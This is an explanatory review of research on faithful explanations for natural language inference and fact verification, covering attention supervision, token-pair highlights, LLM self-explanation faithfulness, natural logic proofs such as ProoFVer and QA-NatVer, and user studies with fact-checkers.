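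Stacey and colleagues list Kim and colleagues' scores next to their own and those from 2019, but the scores are probably not comparable. Where Kim and colleagues report 100% recall, their threshold apparently selected every word, so precision should equal the share of marked words in the 2019 paper, which is 18.5% for the premise and 35.2% for the hypothesis. Their precision is instead 37.6% and 49.2%. Leaving out the neutral pairs, whose premises have no highlights, would raise the premise share only to about 28%. Kim and colleagues must have scored different pairs or counted marked words differently, unless their methods found every marked word while rejecting many others, which seems unlikely. If the threshold did select every word, their hypothesis F1 of 66.0 is no better than highlighting the whole sentence.

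Supervision also improved the labels slightly. Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy on SNLI rose from 89.77% to 90.17%, or about 39 more correct answers among 9,824 test pairs. On SNLI-hard it rose from 79.36% to 80.15%. Accuracy also rose by about 0.9 points on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, but not on ANLI, a deliberately difficult set. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, and accuracy dropped to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard. The benefit therefore came from which words people had chosen, not just from constraining attention.

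As with the 2019 tagger, a high F1 after training on human choices does not make the supervised attention faithful to the model. Stacey and colleagues did not test faithfulness by deleting the attended words. They found that the words most often ranked highest by attention were "man", "outside", "woman" and "people", which are similar to the common words that the 2019 tagger overused.

Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, also cause problems for methods trained without highlights. In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) added Rei and Søgaard's attention layer and penalties to RoBERTa. On uncertainty cues, F1 was only 8.45, compared with 72.42 for the original LSTM version in the same comparison. In one example the layer gave every word a value of 0.99. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the same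 mixing of information across tokens. To fix it, they squared the values before normalising them, which widens the gap between large and small ones. F1 rose to 67.28 on uncertainty cues, and on errors in learners' essays it reached 33.31, against 28.73 for the LSTM.

LIME did badly in these experiments. On a second set of learners' essays, its F1 was 2.09, compared with 16.73 for random scores. A badly placed threshold may explain part of the gap, because LIME did somewhat better than random when judged on its ranking alone. Bujel and colleagues did not test NLI, but their results suggest that LIME's success on e-SNLI may not be typical.

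### Highlighting pairs of words

Thorne and colleagues had concluded that explanations for NLI should compare tokens in pairs. Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of highlight. A token highlight scores each word, a token-pair highlight scores each pair of words, and a span-pair highlight links whole phrases. In Sun's fact-checking example, a token highlight can mark the name "Rodney", but it can't show that the name in the claim corresponds to the same name in the evidence.

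Pairs of words matter for deletion tests too. Suppose that removing either "smiling" or "frowning" lowers the probability of contradiction from 0.9 to 0.2, and removing both also leaves it at 0.2. Each word alone appears to account for 0.7, but so do the two together, rather than 1.4. Scoring the words separately doesn't show that the model's prediction of contradiction depends on both being present.

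The thesis includes a framework, published at NAACL in 2025, for evaluating the three kinds of highlight on the same properties. A second framework, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, evaluates highlights that are meant to show how language models use the text they are given. Overall, Sun holds that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task. A pair highlight may suit NLI better in form, but it still needs a faithfulness test, because a method can link two words that the model never compared.

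### Language models explaining themselves

Large language models can write out reasons for their answers, and these reasons need not point to words in the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on e-SNLI and other datasets. Oana-Maria Camburu, who led the work on e-SNLI, co-wrote the paper. The test inserts a word or phrase, rather than deleting one, and checks whether the answer changes. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to wanting credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

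Each insertion has an influence I, which is 1 if the answer changed, and a mention M, which is 1 if the explanation refers to the inserted text. The faithfulness score is the correlation between I and M over the dataset. A model whose explanations always mention the insertion, or never do, scores zero. If half of the insertions changed the answer and the errors were evenly split, a score of 0.6 would mean that I and M matched in 80% of cases.

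Cheah and colleagues worked with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both small by 2026 standards, and both scored near zero at first. Training the models to answer yes or no to whether an insertion had influenced them raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence to over 0.66, but their explanations still mostly failed to mention the influential words. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever influence (I) and mention (M) matched. Human highlights would not work as a target because the right explanation depends on what influences the particular model and can change during training.

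The faithfulness score rose to as much as 0.664 on the training tasks and 0.691 on StrategyQA, a question-answering dataset that the models had not trained on. The training transferred much less well to other kinds of influence. After training on random insertions only, Llama improved a little at disclosing phrases that carried a user's bias, but Qwen did not, and training on the biased phrases did not help with random words. The test also covers only inserted text, so a model could pass it without disclosing that it relied on a word already in the hypothesis, such as "nobody".

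## From highlights to proofs in fact verification, 2021 to 2026

Two years after the NLI paper, its first two authors used token-level explanations in fact verification. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2021) wanted a system to rewrite a false claim so that the evidence supports it, instead of only labelling it. For example, the system should change "France is in South America" to "France is in Europe". Evidence would also support "France is a republic", but that rewrite doesn't correct the error.

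There was no large dataset of claims paired with corrections, so they split the job in two. A masker blanks out some words of the claim, and a corrector, built on the language model T5, fills the blanks using sentences retrieved from Wikipedia. The corrector learns by restoring the original wording of FEVER claims, so it never needs to see a correction. The masker has to remove the words that make the claim false, and Thorne and Vlachos saw a parallel with token-level explanation. They compared several maskers, including:

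- LIME, which scores words by how their removal changes the output of a FEVER classifier
- a white-box masker by Darsh Shah and colleagues, which reads the internal states of another FEVER classifier and predicts which masks would change its verdict to "not enough information"
- a simple rule that masks every claim word missing from the evidence and uses no classifier

They did not test the 2019 attention method. Four members of their lab, none of them an author, judged 200 outputs from each system. The figures below are for retrieved evidence:

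| Masker | Masks used to train the corrector | Claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random | 24.0% |
| LIME | LIME | 19.8% |
| White-box | White-box | 23.9% |
| Simple rule | Random | 40.0% |
| Simple rule | Simple rule | 20.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 24% as the best result without training on corrections, but its table includes one of 40.0%. A model trained on corrections reached 48.9%.

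The simple rule won only when the corrector was trained on random masks. When each corrector was trained on its own masker's output, the three scores were within about four points, a gap that could easily be chance with 200 outputs each. The judges never saw the white-box masker paired with a corrector trained on random masks. That pairing scored 0.452 on SARI, an automatic score based on the words a rewrite keeps, adds and deletes, between LIME's 0.419 and the rule's 0.478. The white-box masker is therefore probably closer to the rule than the judges' scores of 23.9% and 40.0% suggest.

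LIME often masked too much. In 15% of claims it masked more than five words in a row, which could leave the corrector too little text to tell what the claim was about. For instance, the corrector turned a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign into one about her date of birth. LIME could also leave the error unmasked. In "Ghost, the film was released in 1994", it masked nearly everything except the wrong year.

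With retrieved evidence, the white-box masker masked nothing in 41% of claims, and the corrector copied them. With the evidence chosen by FEVER's annotators, the masker masked at least one word in every claim. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the difference to noise in the retrieved sentences. Copying could still be the right behaviour for claims that were already true, which made up about 41% of the test set.

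This experiment tests whether a highlight marks the words that need changing, which is different from faithfulness. If a classifier is biased, a faithful highlight may mark "did not" when the factual error is elsewhere. The rule avoids this problem because it has no classifier to explain. It compares the words of the claim directly with those of the evidence, which the 2019 model did not do.

### Natural logic proofs

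In their survey, Guo and colleagues object that attention highlights, used to justify a verdict, may not be faithful and are hard to interpret for people who don't know the model's architecture. They also consider showing the retrieved evidence a weak justification, because it doesn't explain how the system got from the evidence to the verdict. Written explanations are easier to read, but a model can write a convincing one that doesn't match its decision process. Systems that apply logical rules avoid this problem, but the ones in the survey could check only claims that fit the format of a database of facts.

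Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, instead used natural logic, a proof system that works on ordinary sentences. ProoFVer goes through the claim from left to right, replaces each phrase with a matching phrase from the evidence, and labels each replacement with one of six relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Claim phrase → evidence phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The phrases mean the same | "was born" → "born" |
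| Forward entailment | The evidence is more specific, so the claim follows | "book" → "novel" |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence is too general to establish the claim | "novel" → "book" |
| Negation | Exactly one of the two applies | "a short story" → "not a short story" |
| Alternation | At most one of the two applies | "short story" → "novel" |
| Independence | None of the above | "feeds" → "attracting" |

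Negation and alternation differ because a poem is neither a short story nor a novel, but everything either is or isn't a short story.

A finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, turns the relations into a verdict. It starts at "supported". Equivalence and forward entailment leave it there, negation and alternation move it to "refuted", and reverse entailment and independence move it to "not enough information". From "refuted", a negation moves it back to "supported", and an alternation moves it to "not enough information".

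In the paper's main example, the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel. The first and last of the proof's three steps replace a phrase with an equivalent one, and the middle step replaces "short story" with "novel", an alternation. The automaton therefore stays at "supported", moves to "refuted" and remains there. A token-level explanation could have marked "short story" and "novel", but would not have shown that the two phrases correspond or that they conflict.

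BART, a pretrained language model, generates the proof. It can only use claim phrases copied from the claim and evidence phrases copied from the evidence. Training it required proofs for FEVER's 145,449 training claims. None existed, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically by aligning phrases, looking up relations in dictionaries and databases, and discarding any sequence of relations that led to the wrong verdict. To choose among the remaining sequences, they used FEVER's records of how annotators had altered each claim, which Thorne and Vlachos had released for their work on corrections. Without those records, accuracy on the development set fell from 80.23% to 58.29%.

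ProoFVer's best version labelled 79.47% of FEVER's test claims correctly, the highest accuracy on the public leaderboard at the time. Schuster and colleagues had built Symmetric FEVER from balanced pairs so that the claim alone gives no clue to the label. ProoFVer scored 81.70% on it, against 68.49% for the best baseline, a neural classifier called CorefBERT. After further training on part of Symmetric FEVER, the two scored almost the same, at 85.88% and 85.45%. That training lowered CorefBERT's accuracy on the original FEVER claims by more than nine points and ProoFVer's by less than three.

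Krishna and colleagues also compared the proofs with human highlights. For the highlights, they used the words that FEVER's annotators had removed from a Wikipedia fact when turning it into a claim, rather than asking people to mark words. They kept 300 claims for which the removed words formed a single phrase in the evidence. ProoFVer's token-level F1 was 93.28, against 87.61 for the better of two attention baselines. The baselines had an advantage they would not have in practice, because each claim's cut-off was the one that agreed best with the human words. ProoFVer also had an advantage, because its training proofs drew on records of the same kind of edit. All the scores are high partly because the comparison excluded evidence words that also appear in the claim, which removed many possible mistakes.

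A further experiment tested whether people could predict the system's verdict, even when that verdict was wrong. The 15 participants were researchers or data scientists, but none knew how natural logic determines a verdict. They saw the relations as English phrases, such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span". They predicted correctly 81.67% of the time with proofs and 69.44% with evidence alone. Some of this gain may come from having less to read, because the proofs came with only the evidence sentences they used, while the evidence-only condition showed all five retrieved sentences. When the verdict was "not enough information", proofs made almost no difference (66.67% against 65%), because participants often supplied the missing information from their own knowledge.

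### How far "faithful by construction" goes

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer "faithful by construction" because the verdict depends only on the relations in the proof. This is true of the last step, since anyone can run the automaton on the relations and get the same verdict, whereas nobody can recompute a neural classifier's verdict from its attention weights alone. But a neural network chooses the relations, and it isn't guaranteed to choose each one by comparing the two phrases next to it.

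Readers can trace some of the errors reported in the ProoFVer paper by checking the steps of the proof, which they could not do with only a label. For the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", the system labelled two steps as negations. They cancelled out, and the verdict was "supported", although the evidence calls the series a comedy drama. Another claim states that the song "Hot Right Now" "is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh". ProoFVer treated the phrase as following from evidence that the song is by DJ Fresh, and it produced the same relations when the researchers deleted "mistakenly".

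Other errors are more troubling because the proof is wrong even though the verdict is right. In *QA-NatVer*, Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) had people check 114 relations from proofs for 20 claims. Their new system and ProoFVer had reached the same verdict on every claim, but the annotators judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's relations correct, compared with 63.4% of ProoFVer's. Even when the claim and evidence phrases were identical, ProoFVer failed to choose equivalence in about 16.3% of cases.

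A system can get so many relations wrong and still label most claims correctly because different sequences can lead to the same verdict. For example, replacing equivalence with forward entailment leaves the automaton at "supported". Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned "shortcuts" from its automatically generated training proofs. This seems likely because the filtering removed sequences with the wrong verdict but could keep those with wrong relations. The network may in effect settle on a verdict first, then write relations that lead to it. If so, the proof would determine the verdict but, like highlights, fail to show why the network favoured it.

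QA-NatVer makes such shortcuts harder by asking a language model a separate yes-or-no question for each relation, such as whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other. Each question contains only the two phrases, so the model can't use the rest of the claim to answer it. If several answers are yes, the system picks the most probable relation, and if none are, it defaults to independence. It also tries different ways of dividing the claim. For example, "was incapable" and "of writing" mean little if each is compared separately with the evidence, but "was incapable of writing" clearly conflicts with "she also wrote four books".

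QA-NatVer chooses among possible proofs by summing the average probability of the relations in each proof and the probability that the language model assigns to the proof's verdict given the whole claim and all the evidence. The second score raises accuracy from 60.3% to 64.0%, but it weakens the case that the proofs are faithful. An opaque judgement of the whole claim helps decide which proof, and therefore which verdict, the user sees, and no step of the proof records that judgement.

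QA-NatVer needs far less training data than ProoFVer. With 32 training claims, it reached 64.0% on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer reached 36.2% with the same claims and 78.5% with the full training set. In a study, six participants predicted QA-NatVer's verdict from its proof 90% of the time, against 76.9% for ProoFVer. Two successors from 2024 extended natural logic proofs to tables and combined them with large language models in a zero-shot setting, meaning without training examples for the task. Tables are difficult because they often require arithmetic, and ProoFVer could not compare two ranges of years.

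In *SoK*, a September 2026 review of 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues distinguish proofs from highlights. They count a method as formal only if it produces something an independent tool could check, such as a logical derivation but not an attention map. ProoFVer meets this standard for the step from relations to verdict, but rerunning the automaton can't check whether "feeds" and "attracting" are independent.

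Kekatos and colleagues warn about a similar gap in systems that translate claims into formal logic. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof is about a different claim, and they call the result a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. Natural logic avoids the translation, but a wrong relation has much the same effect. The review nevertheless credits ProoFVer with guaranteeing by construction that the evidence entails the justification, which is hard to reconcile with annotators rejecting more than a third of its relations.

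The review also notes that FEVER and the other standard datasets contain no reference proofs, so a system gets the same score for a label with or without a valid proof. For example, ProoFVer scores almost ten points higher than QA-NatVer on FEVER accuracy, although its proofs contain more errors.

Even a correct proof covers only the evidence that the search found, so a missing document can make it worthless. Kekatos and colleagues also accept Chan and colleagues' objection that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than it states; spotting such claims is part of a fact-checker's job.

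### What fact-checkers and other users need

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about what they wanted from automated tools. Nine wanted a tool to explain its process, nine stressed that others should be able to replicate a fact-check, and eight wanted explanations of uncertainty. Only three explicitly raised faithfulness, though a replicable explanation would have to meet some of the same demands as a faithful one.

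A proof provides some of what the interviewees wanted. One Polish fact-checker described the ideal summary of an article as a list of arguments that fully justify the verdict at the end. If the arguments don't justify it, the team goes back to work on the article. The interviewees also wanted to know which part of the evidence had led to a verdict, and a proof shows this phrase by phrase.

But they also asked about the search: which sources a tool checked, what terms it used and why it considered a document relevant. ProoFVer's proofs cover only what happens after the search. Fact-checkers also prefer primary sources such as court records and official data, whereas FEVER systems rely on Wikipedia. They were less interested in technical detail. One journalist recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page paper on deep learning, which she couldn't follow. Several didn't know how to interpret confidence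 scores, and one said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a source's author had often had papers retracted.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) later tested explanations of this sort on the general public. In *Show me the evidence*, they showed 208 online workers eight claims each from fact-checking websites. For every claim, participants saw an AI verdict with a certainty percentage and could open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and had five minutes per claim.

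One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, a second saw one of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty. To produce the uncertainty explanations, the software first highlighted phrases in the claim and evidence that agreed or conflicted, then had a language model describe how they affected its certainty. Within each group, the AI was right about some claims and wrong about others, and its certainty was above 50% for some and below 50% for others.

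| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71.43% | 76.09% | 72.83% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32.14% | 39.49% | 35.51% |
| Reported using the evidence | 64.82% | 71.01% | 67.75% |
| Reported using the explanation | 59.46% | 61.41% | 34.42% |

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether that verdict was right or wrong. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of decisions and the explanation in 51.8%, although the second figure includes the control group, which had only the restatement. Explanations did reduce how much people read. In the control group, 83% of participants opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explanations and 57% of those who saw verdict explanations.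 Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

This last pattern is a concern if an explanation is convincing but unfaithful, since the people most inclined to believe it are also the least likely to check it. In this experiment the explanations always argued for the AI's verdict, even when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that readily available evidence may have limited the damage, but every group had access to it, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The experiment also did not test word highlights or natural logic proofs. Warren and colleagues do cite an earlier study relevant to highlights, in which explanations that marked important input features did not change how people judged the truth of news stories, but made them rely more on the AI when it was wrong.

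The researchers had removed the names of the sources from the evidence documents so that participants' opinions of the sources would not affect the results. Many participants complained that this made the documents hard to trust. Some looked for other signs of reliability and gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, although nothing showed where the numbers came from.
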